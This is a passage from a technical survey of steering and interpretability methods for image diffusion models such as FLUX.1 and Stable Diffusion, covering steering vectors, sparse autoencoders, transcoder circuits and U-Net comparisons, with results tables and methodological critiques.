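Ordinary guidance runs the model with and without the prompt, so the experimenter also has to decide whether to steer one run or both. Guidance multiplies a change in the prompted velocity by the guidance strength w, and a change in the unprompted velocity by 1 − w. With w = 4.5, adding 1 to both velocities changes the result by 4.5 − 3.5 = 1, while adding 1 to the prompted velocity alone changes it by 4.5. Zaleska and colleagues steer only the prompted run. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, vectors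 trained for that run alone recovered more of the improvements than vectors trained for both. This choice doesn't arise in FLUX.1-dev, which runs only once per step.

### Computing a new direction for each picture

A fixed vector can't adjust to where the eyes are in a particular portrait. FluxSpace (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2024), an editing method for FLUX.1-dev, instead computes its directions as it generates the image. It runs each attention layer in the double-stream blocks with three prompts: the original, the edit (such as "eyeglasses") and an empty prompt.

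FluxSpace uses the layer's output for the empty prompt to estimate what the layer contributes without any text. It removes the part of the edit output that points along this estimate, multiplies the rest by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the original output. If the edit output is (3, 4) and the empty output is (1, 0), FluxSpace removes (3, 0) and adds a multiple of (0, 4). A mask restricts the change to image tokens that respond strongly to the edit prompt. The derivation behind SHIFT is a weaker objection to adding a vector at this site, because FluxSpace recomputes its direction from the current state at every layer.

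For broad changes of appearance, FluxSpace also shifts the CLIP summary towards the edit prompt. In one example, this shift turned a portrait photograph into a comic-style picture with all other steering switched off. The CLIP vector did little to remove Snoopy in SHIFT. The summary may therefore control overall style more than particular objects, but one portrait is weak evidence.

Dalva and colleagues compared five editors on 60 pictures:

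| Method | Eyeglasses: match with text | Eyeglasses: similarity to original | Smile: match with text | Smile: similarity to original | User rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | 0.372 | 0.864 | 0.363 | 0.866 | 3.04 |
| TurboEdit | 0.363 | 0.832 | 0.369 | 0.848 | 2.75 |
| Sliders-FLUX | 0.288 | 0.836 | 0.362 | 0.827 | 3.34 |
| RF-Inversion | 0.305 | 0.935 | 0.344 | 0.883 | 2.91 |
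| FluxSpace | 0.318 | 0.942 | 0.350 | 0.904 | 4.19 |

FluxSpace preserved the original image best, and the 50 participants clearly preferred it. Its edits matched the text less well than those of LEDITS++ and TurboEdit, which run on other models. The researchers chose the strength and starting step separately for each edit, using a strength of 5 from step 3 for eyeglasses and 8 from step 5 for smiles. Earlier starts allowed larger changes but preserved less of the original. The paper shows the effects of the mask and starting step only in example pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the precision comes from the direction itself.

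### Matching the spread as well as the average

Adding a constant moves the average of a set of states but leaves their spread unchanged. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, point out that this can produce states unlike any the model met in training. Their remedy, activation transport, gives each channel its own linear map,

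T(a) = ω·a + β

To fit ω and β, the method sorts the channel's values under each set of prompts, pairs the two lists by rank, and finds the line that best maps one list to the other. Plain addition is the special case ω = 1.

Suppose a channel has an average of 0 and a spread of 1 in ordinary pictures, and an average of 5 and a spread of 0.2 in watercolours. For a state with the value 2, adding the mean difference gives 7, which is ten spreads above the watercolour average. The linear map gives 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4, only two spreads above it. The experimenter chooses a strength λ between 0 and 1 and uses (1 − λ)·a + λ·T(a), where a is the original state and T is the linear map, so full strength replaces the state with the map's output. The researchers fit the maps one layer at a time, with the earlier maps already active, to avoid counting the same change repeatedly.

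In FLUX.1 schnell, Rodríguez and colleagues steered blocks 0 to 33, because steering the blocks closest to the output tended to damage the pictures. They fitted the maps on 2,048 captions with and without added style terms. In both FLUX.1 schnell and SDXL, a U-Net, the style was strongest at λ = 1. In SDXL, the share of pictures with the desired style rose from about 12% to about 95%, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

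The method also failed in some FLUX.1 examples, where the sketch and watercolour styles remained weak. When prompts excluded an object, as in "without a gorilla", the linear maps sometimes failed to remove a gorilla or a white bear, and high strengths changed other parts of the picture.

Later work has refined the approach. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) tested a version based on control theory in FLUX.1 schnell, where it outperformed the mean-difference version of activation transport on cyberpunk and steampunk styles at strengths of 0.4 to 0.8. *LinEAS* (2025) trains the maps for all layers together from only 32 examples of each kind, but its image experiments used DMD2, a one-step model, instead of Flux.

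### Intermediate states may lie off the line

Even if adding a vector turns straight hair into curly hair, adding half of it may not produce wavy hair. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested this in FLUX.1 using concepts with five ordered levels, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated an image for each level from the same noise and compared what block 18 added to the image tokens.

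The three middle levels were far from the line between the two ends. On a scale from 0 (on the line) to 1 (displaced at right angles to it), they typically scored above 0.7. When the team increased the strength of a linear steering vector, the hair stayed straight and then suddenly became curly. Human age was closer to a line, and linear steering worked better for it.

Their alternative, KANSteer, learns a curve through the five levels. It estimates where the current state lies on the curve and adds the vector from there to a point further along, so the vector changes as the concept progresses. The table shows averages over the concepts. The directional score is the one used in the editing tests, and FID here compares the steered pictures with pictures generated directly from prompts for each level.

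| Model | Directional score, straight | Directional score, curved | FID, straight | FID, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

Butt and colleagues fitted the curve once, on one-step generation with schnell, and used it unchanged in the other two settings. This is further evidence that directions carry over between the two models. The curve was also better than the line at reaching the last two levels when they fitted both on the first three.

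However, unlike a fixed vector, the curved method can bend and adapt to each state. Testing a separate mean-difference vector for each level would help separate the effects of these two advantages. If the vector from straight to wavy hair reliably produced wavy hair, plain addition would still work for a chosen level, and only the smooth path between levels would require a curve. Even the curve left 47% of the variation in the states' displacements unexplained in one-step generation, compared with 62% for the line.

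### When plain addition is enough

Plain addition is most useful for strengthening or suppressing something the model can already draw, such as nudity, an artistic style or general visual appeal, when the rest of the picture doesn't need to stay the same. It is less useful for removing a hat from one particular portrait, as SHIFT's results for glasses, hats and smiles show. Without steering, these features appeared in 85% of the pictures on average. SHIFT also measured how much the picture changed outside the region of the feature, using LPIPS (0 for identical pictures) and DINOv2 similarity (1 for identical pictures).

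| Strength γ | Feature still present | LPIPS outside the region | DINOv2 similarity outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 72% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 49% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The vectors changed the rest of the picture before they were strong enough to reliably remove the feature. At the lowest strength, most of the features were still there, but the rest of the picture had already changed noticeably. At the highest strength, almost half of the pictures still had the feature, and its surroundings were very different. This makes sense because the vectors act on the text from the first step, when the layout forms, and every image token can attend to that text. Using a mask and starting at a later step, as in FluxSpace, should limit the unwanted changes.

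A vector can also reproduce side effects of the behaviour it imitates. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors trained for PickScore reduced the variety among pictures of the same prompt to 52% of the original model's, and a measure of colour variation to 54%. The model trained with reinforcement learning showed almost the same reductions, so they come from optimising for PickScore rather than from using a constant vector.

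Constant vectors are less effective when the model has to learn something new. Meral and colleagues used them to imitate models that had been trained in other ways to draw six fictional people. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness from that training, but small weight changes with the same number of parameters recovered more.

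## Do sparse dictionaries find usable features and circuits?

An experimenter building a steering vector has to choose a concept in advance and write prompts that contain it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from the model's internal states without a list of concepts, and the experimenter then works out what each direction represents. Each direction can also serve as a steering vector.

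### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a state

An SAE approximates a state x as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The common TopK version uses two formulas:

z = TopK(W_enc·(x − b))

y = W_dec·z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, and the reconstruction y is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its score. The vectors b and b_dec are learned constants. Training minimises the average squared difference between x and y.

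Suppose the state has two channels and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and the constants are zero, the state (3, 4) gets the scores 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the largest score is kept, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4). If (0.6, 0.8) represents a concept, the dictionary has a feature for it, while neither channel alone would reveal it. A dictionary can have many more features than the state has channels because only a few are active at once.

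### Dead features in FLUX.1

Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on the image stream of FLUX.1 schnell, mostly at block 18, using 256 × 256-pixel images generated in one step. Without normalisation, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they were almost never active. An extra training loss to revive them didn't solve the problem. These dictionaries could still explain over 60% of the variance, and the remaining features, fewer than 1,000, seemed interpretable.

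The likely cause is that a few dozen directions hold most of the stream's variance. If one direction has a variance of 10,000 and another a variance of 1, losing the second completely adds only as much reconstruction error as losing 0.01% of the variance in the first. Learning features for the second therefore does little to reduce the training loss.

Whitening the states reduced the share of dead features to below 30%. The team rotated the states onto their principal components, then shifted and scaled each component to have zero mean and unit variance. Standardising the channels without the rotation worked about as well.

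Whitening gives every component equal weight in the reconstruction error, including any that later blocks hardly use. With or without whitening, the training error doesn't measure how much the image depends on a given direction.

### Reading and steering with FLUX.1 features

Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check whether the features were interpretable. For each feature, Gemini received pictures with the active regions painted blue and described what they had in common. It then judged whether individual pictures fitted the description. Features from a dictionary of 64,000, with k = 64, generally scored higher than single neurons in the feed-forward layers, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

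The team also tested ITDA, which builds its dictionary from actual states instead of learned directions, and it scored about as well as the SAE. On inspection, ITDA's features mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's captured more concrete objects such as hats and faces. The score doesn't reflect this difference, which matters because someone who wants to add a hat needs object features.

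The team steered images by adding a feature's decoder column to the image tokens in a chosen area. The effect often matched the pictures in which the feature was most active, but only when the prompt was already related to the feature. An anime-style feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a feature could remove only small details and required more complex prompts. The examples steered only the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering at every step left noticeable artefacts.

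Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature at this depth has little effect unless it relates to what earlier blocks have already represented. Another possible reason is that the SAE learned only from the first step, when the latent is pure noise, while the steering continued into later steps, where the same direction may have a different effect. Repeating the anime test with one-step generation would help separate the two explanations.

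### Moving features from one picture to another

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) more systematically measured the effect of switching on features, but mainly in SDXL Turbo, a U-Net that generates images in one to four steps. They trained SAEs on what four of its transformer blocks add to the residual stream, using 384 million vectors per block. Their best dictionaries had 5,120 features with k = 160.

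Their benchmark, RIEBench, transfers features between two pictures that differ in one respect, for example a bunny and a pig:

1. The model generates both pictures from the same noise, and a segmentation model outlines the two animals.
2. The method ranks the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is in the pig than in the bunny.
3. The model generates the bunny again, while the method adds the most pig-like features and subtracts the most bunny-like ones inside the outlines.
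4. LPIPS measures how far the result has moved from the original bunny, and CLIP measures how well it matches the pig prompt.

The test covered 296 pairs in nine categories of edit. For a given amount of change, SAE features matched the new prompt better than single neurons in every category except deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere. They also beat a simple form of steering that transfers the blocks' entire updates inside the outlines. That baseline was still highly effective, and the SAE results approached it as the number of transferred features grew, so the SAE's advantage is that it can transfer less.

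The features also worked in SDXL, which takes many steps and uses guidance. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to both the prompted and the unprompted run had no visible effect, even at double strength. Adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the unprompted run worked best, as expected, since guidance amplifies the difference between the two.

For FLUX.1 schnell, Surkov and colleagues trained one SAE, with 12,288 features and k = 20, on what block 18 adds to the image stream. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, generated by schnell in four steps and by dev in 25. They added the chosen feature's direction to the output of every block from 18 onwards, 39 times per step. The pictures show that the direction can influence FLUX.1, but not that adding it at block 18 alone would be enough.

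### Making the dictionary depend on the denoising step

An SAE trained on many denoising steps has to read states whose scale and content change as the noise fades. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, address this by adjusting the state before it reaches the encoder:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network computes the scale and shift for each channel from the time t. Suppose a feature raises a channel to 10 at an early step and to 40 at a late one. Multiplying the early value by 4 and leaving the late value unchanged makes both 40, so the encoder can detect the feature at both steps.

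Averaged over PixArt-α's 28 blocks, the time input lowered the squared error on unseen pictures from 0.0123 to 0.0102, but raised the cosine similarity between the states and their reconstructions only from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens raised the similarity more, to 0.962, even without the time input.

A harder test is to replace the model's states with their reconstructions and let generation continue. The table shows FID (lower is better) and two T2I-CompBench scores for how well the images match their prompts (higher is better).

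| Model | States | FID | Colours | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | Original | 7.30 | 0.688 | 0.412 |
| PixArt-α | Plain SAE | 7.93 | 0.602 | 0.352 |
| PixArt-α | TIDE | 7.45 | 0.647 | 0.392 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Original | 10.09 | 0.612 | 0.401 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Plain SAE | 10.18 | 0.489 | 0.314 |
| FLUX.1-dev | TIDE | 10.13 | 0.549 | 0.356 |

In FLUX.1-dev, the FID hardly changes, but the colour score falls by a fifth with the plain SAE and by a tenth with TIDE. The pictures are about as realistic as before but follow the prompt less closely. The part of the state that the dictionary fails to reconstruct evidently includes some information from the prompt.

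How much reconstruction degrades the output also depends on depth. In PixArt-α, using reconstructed states at block 4 raised the FID to 10.49 and lowered the score on complex prompts to 0.141. At the last block, the figures were 7.34 and 0.349. Huang and colleagues conclude that deeper layers have richer semantics and tolerate the replacement better. A simpler explanation is that errors introduced at block 4 pass through all the later blocks.

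Editing TIDE's features can also suppress a broad category of content. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net, it reduced the rate of unsafe images on the I2P prompts from 17.8% to 0.64%. It also clearly worsened image quality, raising the FID from 16.40 to 19.72.

### Near-perfect reconstruction from very few features

Dead features also occur in diffusion transformers other than FLUX.1. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 dictionaries of 18,432 features each on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two transformers that generate an image in one step. The dictionaries covered five blocks per model, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input or the SAE's starting bias.

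One TopK dictionary, trained on an early block of Nitro-1-PixArt, explained 0.9997 of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features, or about 280. Of 184 features the researchers sampled, only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures, the minimum they considered enough evidence to interpret a feature.

They pool all channels when calculating variance, which makes such a high figure easier to reach because constant differences between channels count as variance. If one channel is always 40 and another always 0, the pooled variance is 400 although neither channel ever changes, and the SAE can reproduce both with its constant term alone. A dictionary trained on a model with massive channels could therefore score highly before it has learned anything about individual pictures.

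Starting the SAE's bias at the average state increased the share of features in use in every matched comparison. Depth also had a large effect. Every matched dictionary explained less variance in the deepest block studied than in the earliest, but used more of its features. At that depth in Nitro-1-PixArt, a TopK dictionary with this bias explained 94.5% of the variance and used nearly all its features.

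### Steering with one retrieved feature

To edit an image with a dictionary of 18,432 unlabelled features, a user must first find the right feature. Xu and colleagues collect the 64 image patches that best represent each feature and encode them with SigLIP 2, a model that places pictures and text in a common space. They average the encodings, giving more weight to patches where the feature is more active. A user can then enter a phrase such as "red dress" and retrieve the feature whose average is closest to the phrase's encoding.

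A direct search for redness can return a feature for dresses instead. A contrastive search subtracts the encoding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and looks for the feature closest to the difference.

The method then adds the feature's decoder direction u, scaled to length 1, to the tokens inside an outline of the dress at every step:

h ← h + ρ · R(t) · u

R(t) is the typical length of the states at that step and ρ is the strength, so ρ = 0.15 adds a vector about 15% as long as a typical state. Scaling by R(t) avoids the problem that a fixed-length vector has less effect when the states are longer.

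The benchmark pairs each of 100 visual attributes, such as colours, materials and textures, with ten contexts, giving 1,000 cases. As a baseline, the team used a dense direction computed from the difference between the model's states for the original picture and for a picture generated from the target prompt. The table gives the average increase, multiplied by 1,000, in SigLIP 2's score for how well the outlined region matches the request. SANA-Sprint was distilled from SANA, and the team reused its dictionaries for SANA.

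| Model | One feature, direct search | One feature, contrastive search | Dense direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

These single-feature figures are averages over 15 dictionaries. With the best dictionary, a single feature achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt, even though the search for the feature never uses the target picture.

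However, the team tested several strengths in each case and used the one with the highest score. Suppose five strengths change the score by −2, 1, 3, 0 and −1. The average change is only 0.2, but the benchmark records 3. Even a useless feature could show a gain this way, and the comparison doesn't include randomly chosen features. The team also used SigLIP 2 to select the feature, determine the best strength and measure the result. A user who has to pick one strength in advance should expect a smaller gain.

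Improving the match inside the outline sometimes came with more change outside it. On SANA-Sprint, the dictionary with the largest gain changed the surroundings more than the dense direction did, with an LPIPS distance of 0.166 against 0.147. Contrastive search improved the match for every dictionary in all three models, but it usually reduced the change outside the outline on Nitro-1-PixArt and increased it on SANA. In one example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the outline without improving the match.

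The benchmark also has little bearing on the limit that Shabalin and colleagues found with "A person", because the dress is already in the picture and the feature only has to change its appearance.

### From features to circuits

An SAE shows which features are active at one point in the network, but it doesn't show how an earlier feature activates a later one, because the feed-forward layers in between are nonlinear. Mazur and colleagues therefore trained transcoders, which predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features. Their transcoders reconstructed the output about as accurately as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurately.

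One team replaced the text and image feed-forward layers in blocks 0 to 15 of FLUX.1 schnell with 32 transcoders, each with 49,152 features. They left attention, normalisation and blocks 16 to 56 unchanged. Each transcoder also received the time t, but only the text transcoders needed it in the two blocks the team checked.

With all 32 transcoders in place, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original model's over 512 prompts. The images kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The transcoders therefore only approximate FLUX.1 and are unreliable for studying its fine detail.

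To trace a circuit, the team studies one prompt and one denoising step at a time. It holds the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their actual values and adds back the transcoders' errors, so the modified model gives the same output as the original apart from rounding. The input to any chosen target feature is then a sum of contributions. An earlier feature contributes

A = z · (g ⊙ gate) · d

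where z is its activation, d its decoder direction and "gate" the factor from adaptive normalisation. The vector g gives the effect on the target of a small change in each channel. With z = 2, d = (0.6, 0.8), a gate of (0.5, 1) and g = (1, 0.5), the contribution is 2 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.4. Repeating this for the most influential sources produces a graph that leads back to the prompt and the noisy latent.

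The graphs are only partial explanations. For image features, earlier features in a trimmed graph account for 46% of the total and error terms for 30%. For text features, earlier features account for 84%. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph also can't explain why the model attends where it does.

### Which paths from text to image did the graphs reveal?

The text's influence on image features falls quickly over the denoising steps. For 20 image features, text sources accounted for 89.9% of the attribution at the first of schnell's four steps and 5.4% at the last. FLUX.1-dev showed a similar shift, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed a smaller one.

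Suppressing the text features for "cat" confirmed the pattern. Doing so in the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures, while doing so in the last two steps removed it from none. SHIFT's text vectors also had almost no effect in the last two steps.

The graphs also helped explain why the model draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. An image feature in block 10 is active on red regions of any object. Text features for "white" lower its input, but features on the words "stop sign", which the model associates with red, raise it more. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three of these text features. For comparison, they also tried choosing the other three features by different rules. One annotator labelled the pictures for eight prompts with 30 seeds each, without knowing which method had produced them.

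| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

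Adding text features clearly helps, but the advantage of using the graph is less certain. The difference between 82.1% and 76.7% is not statistically significant, and three of the eight prompts were also in the earlier experiment with these graph features. When a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, the difference in destroyed objects was much smaller. The graph's advantage was larger on FLUX.1-dev (81.9% of wrongly coloured pictures corrected, against 62.7%), but only the vision-language model judged those pictures.

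The blue strawberry prompt accounts for 12.5 of the 13.8 percentage points of damage from the graph method, which destroyed the strawberry with all 30 random seeds. Redness may be so closely tied to strawberries that suppressing the association removes the fruit.

Some paths work by inhibition. For example, a text feature in block 7 is active on the word "dog" and lowers the input to a cat feature. Suppressing the dog features turned the dog into a cat in one of 36 pictures, and reversing the inhibiting feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36 pictures, but the combined test also used different strengths, so it doesn't isolate the inhibiting feature's effect.

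The graphs for position led to text features for "left" and "right" in block 7. Strengthening "right" and weakening "left" moved a red object to the right half in 68 of 80 pictures. The usable range of strengths was narrow, since tripling the strength made 59 of the 80 pictures unrecognisable.

These experiments suppress a feature by multiplying its activation by a negative number, such as −30 for the cat feature and −80 for the red feature. An activation of 0.5 becomes −15 or −40, far outside the feature's normal range. The results show that the direction can push the picture away from a concept, but setting the activation to zero would better test whether the model normally relies on the feature.

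The team looked through about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept as examples those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked. The success rates therefore don't measure how often a randomly chosen graph would lead to a useful intervention.

### Does a feature that describes a region also control it?

Changing a sparse dictionary feature often has the expected effect, but the pictures in which the feature is active are not enough to tell whether it will. Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features in each of the four SDXL Turbo blocks they studied, using one prompt. In a block that adds local detail, changing six of the nine had the expected effect. Changing the other three did not, although one was clearly active on pavilions and another on the right side of the picture. In the U-Net's middle block, features were active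 on specific regions such as necks or the lower right of faces, but changing them had very subtle effects.

One reason is that the encoder determines when a feature is active, while the decoder determines what the experimenter adds to the stream. A feature can therefore detect tables reliably even if its decoder direction has little effect on later blocks. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why features that match a request well can still disturb the rest of the picture.

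Mazur and colleagues took two image features that are active on reflections, one in block 11 and one in block 12, and suppressed each in 85 pictures of scenes such as a castle reflected in a pond. Suppressing the block 12 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 48 pictures, but left the water or mirror intact in only 18 of those. Suppressing the block 11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 and left the surface intact in 38 of those. The graph had identified the block 11 feature as by far the strongest source of the block 12 feature. Suppressing two weak block 11 sources at the same strength changed nothing, so the effect doesn't come from the size of the intervention alone.

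A vision-language model counted only 16 successful removals for the block 11 feature but rated it as preserving the surface more often. The two features cover nearly the same regions, but one works better for editing them.

Text features can also represent a request correctly without determining the picture. In the prompt "a room without a cat", features for emptiness are active on the word "without", but the model usually draws a cat. Strengthening these features raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to only 12.5%. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures.

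## Do the methods work better on transformers than on U-Nets?

Researchers tried similar methods on U-Nets such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL before FLUX.1 existed. Some of these methods relied on parts of the U-Net that FLUX.1 lacks.

### The path through a U-Net

*SD-Acc* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion's U-Net as a series of downsampling blocks, a middle block and a series of upsampling blocks. Three downsampling steps each halve the latent's width and height. The latent of a 512 × 512 pixel image starts at 64 × 64 and shrinks to 8 × 8 at the middle block, which researchers call the bottleneck. The number of positions falls from 4,096 to 64, while the number of channels per position rises, as *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (2025) explains.

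Each long skip connection in a U-Net copies a state from the downsampling half and attaches it to the input of an upsampling block as extra channels. If the copied state and the block's existing input each have 640 channels, the block receives 1,280. Because the network concatenates these states instead of adding them, it has no single running sum from input to output. *Dynamic Importance in Diffusion U-Net for Enhanced Image Synthesis* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the main path does most of the denoising, while the skip connections supply fine detail.

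Text enters the U-Net studied in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) only through its 16 cross-attention layers: six in the downsampling path, one in the middle block and nine in the upsampling path. All 16 receive the same encoding of the prompt, which the U-Net never changes.

This design makes layer bypass harder. An experimenter can't simply skip a step that halves the resolution, because the next layer is designed for a smaller grid. Skipping smaller units is possible, since the formulas in *FRDiff* (2023) show that each residual unit adds its input back to its output, as a transformer block does. But when the middle units are skipped, the skip connections still deliver earlier states to the upward half, so the damage depends partly on how much image information those connections carry. Avrahami and colleagues ran their vital-layer test only on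 transformers, so they have no U-Net result to compare with FLUX.1's.

The depth lens is even less suited to a U-Net. The output layer requires a full-resolution grid with a fixed number of channels, but a bottleneck state has a lower resolution and a different number of channels. In FLUX.1, every image state has the shape the output head requires.

Researchers can still compare intermediate states by visualising them directly. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) applies one method for improving pictures to both U-Nets and transformers. In two transformers, PixArt-Σ and Hunyuan-DiT, the self-attention features were noisy at first, became cleaner towards the middle and looked sharpest about three-quarters of the way through the network. Intervening there also gave the best FID of the four depths tested. The visualisations omit the last layers,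 which mainly produce the noise the model has to output. The pattern doesn't seem to depend on long skip connections, which Hunyuan-DiT has but PixArt-Σ lacks.

### Editing at the bottleneck

The U-Net's bottleneck was an obvious place for researchers to add vectors. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, named its states "h-space" and studied them in U-Nets trained on pictures of subjects such as faces, dogs and churches. They report that adding the same vector has a similar effect on different pictures and at different denoising steps, and that the effect grows in proportion to the vector's length.

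Their method uses the changed state only to estimate the clean picture. The part of each step that puts noise back still uses the original prediction, because changing both parts would largely cancel the edit. Later work, including *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), looked for more directions in h-space. It also found that swapping bottleneck states between two pictures changes their main content but not their backgrounds, which suggests that the skip connections carry part of the picture.

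FLUX.1 has no bottleneck, since each block processes the same number of image tokens. U-ViT, a transformer with long skip connections but a constant resolution, helps show which part of the U-Net matters for editing. In *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that editing U-ViT's middle layer gave poor pictures or changes unrelated to the source, and that editing worked best at the very beginning of the network.

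Adding a mean-difference direction for an attribute such as a smile worked reliably during the first 30 to 50 of 100 steps. Adding it at all 100 steps erased the original picture, and adding it at only every fifth step didn't easily produce the edit.

Hu and colleagues attribute the failure of edits in the middle of U-ViT to the lack of spatial compression. This is plausible because each position in an 8 × 8 bottleneck covers 64 × 64 pixels, so a vector there can change a large area coherently. Editing at the start of U-ViT has a different advantage because the skip connections carry the edit too. However, the paper doesn't score the failed edits, and its model was trained with a different objective from the U-Nets in the h-space study.

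Long skip connections seem to affect where a network represents meaning. *U-REPA* (2025) trains denoisers to match the states of one layer to those of a separate vision network. The best layer to match is early in an ordinary diffusion transformer, but adding long skip connections moves it to the middle, as in a U-Net. The middle layers of such a hybrid can therefore be a good place to look for meaning, even if editing them works poorly.

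### Swapping prompts in a few layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues tested two ways to locate knowledge in U-Nets (*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, 2024). One of them, causal tracing, corrupts the prompt and then restores the original state of one layer at a time to see which layers bring the concept back. In most of the U-Nets, the effect was spread over many layers.

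Their other method, LocoGen, gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt that omits the concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt in two layers was enough to remove an artist's style. In SDXL, three of the 70 layers, starting at layer 45, controlled style, and a slightly longer run starting at layer 15 controlled objects. A concept can therefore look spread across many layers when a test restores information, but concentrated in a few when a test withholds it.

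DeepFloyd, another U-Net, was an exception because the layers that controlled a fact depended on the prompt. They started at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president. DeepFloyd uses the T5 text encoder, as FLUX.1 does. The encoder may also explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have different control layers despite their similar U-Nets. By contrast, OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, had the same control layers as version 1.5.

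Zarei and colleagues extended prompt swapping to transformers. In PixArt-α, they could replace the prompt encoding directly, as in a U-Net. In FLUX.1, they had to copy text states from a second run. Those states also contain information from that run's image, so the swap changes more than the prompt.

Both groups found that some concepts depend on a few layers and that the layers differ between models. Their results don't show which backbone concentrates knowledge more, because they used different concepts, thresholds and ways of choosing layers.

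### Heads with a fixed prompt

Separate cross-attention also makes it easier to find which heads respond to a concept. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 concepts, such as colour, material and animals. At each denoising step, they recorded which of 34 words, one per concept, received the most attention from each head. With 2,100 pictures and 50 steps per picture, this gave 105,000 results per head. A concept's "head relevance vector" records how often its word received the most attention from each head.

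The team tested the scores by multiplying the heads' attention to the prompt's words by −2, one head after another. In one example, an object lost its copper appearance after they changed the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper was still visible until they had changed 71. In SDXL, which has 1,300 such heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they started with the most relevant, but remained visible until 711 when they started with the least relevant. Multiplying by −2 reverses a head's contribution instead of just removing it, so these numbers don't show how many heads the model normally needs.

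The scores also helped with ambiguous words. Strengthening the heads for colour and weakening those for plants made the model treat "lavender" as a colour. Across ten such prompts with ten seeds each, the rate at which people judged the word misinterpreted fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

This procedure doesn't transfer directly to FLUX.1. In a U-Net, the prompt encoding is fixed, so an experimenter can compute any word's key for any head with one matrix multiplication. In FLUX.1, the key depends on what earlier blocks have added to the word's state, so the extra words would have to pass through the network, as they do in ConceptAttention.

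Joint attention has an advantage in matching words to image regions. Shin and colleagues compared attention maps from SDXL with those from several joint-attention transformers and found the transformers' maps more precise. When they replaced the maps to change "blue daylight" to "red dawn", the transformers made a clean local edit, while SDXL applied the change to the whole picture.

Hu and colleagues' explanation is that in cross-attention, an image token's weights sum to 1 over the text alone, so even a patch of blank wall has to attend to some text token. In joint attention, it can attend to other image tokens instead. The comparison uses one example prompt. Shin and colleagues also found that the maps become noisier as transformers get larger.

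### The same vectors in U-Nets and a transformer

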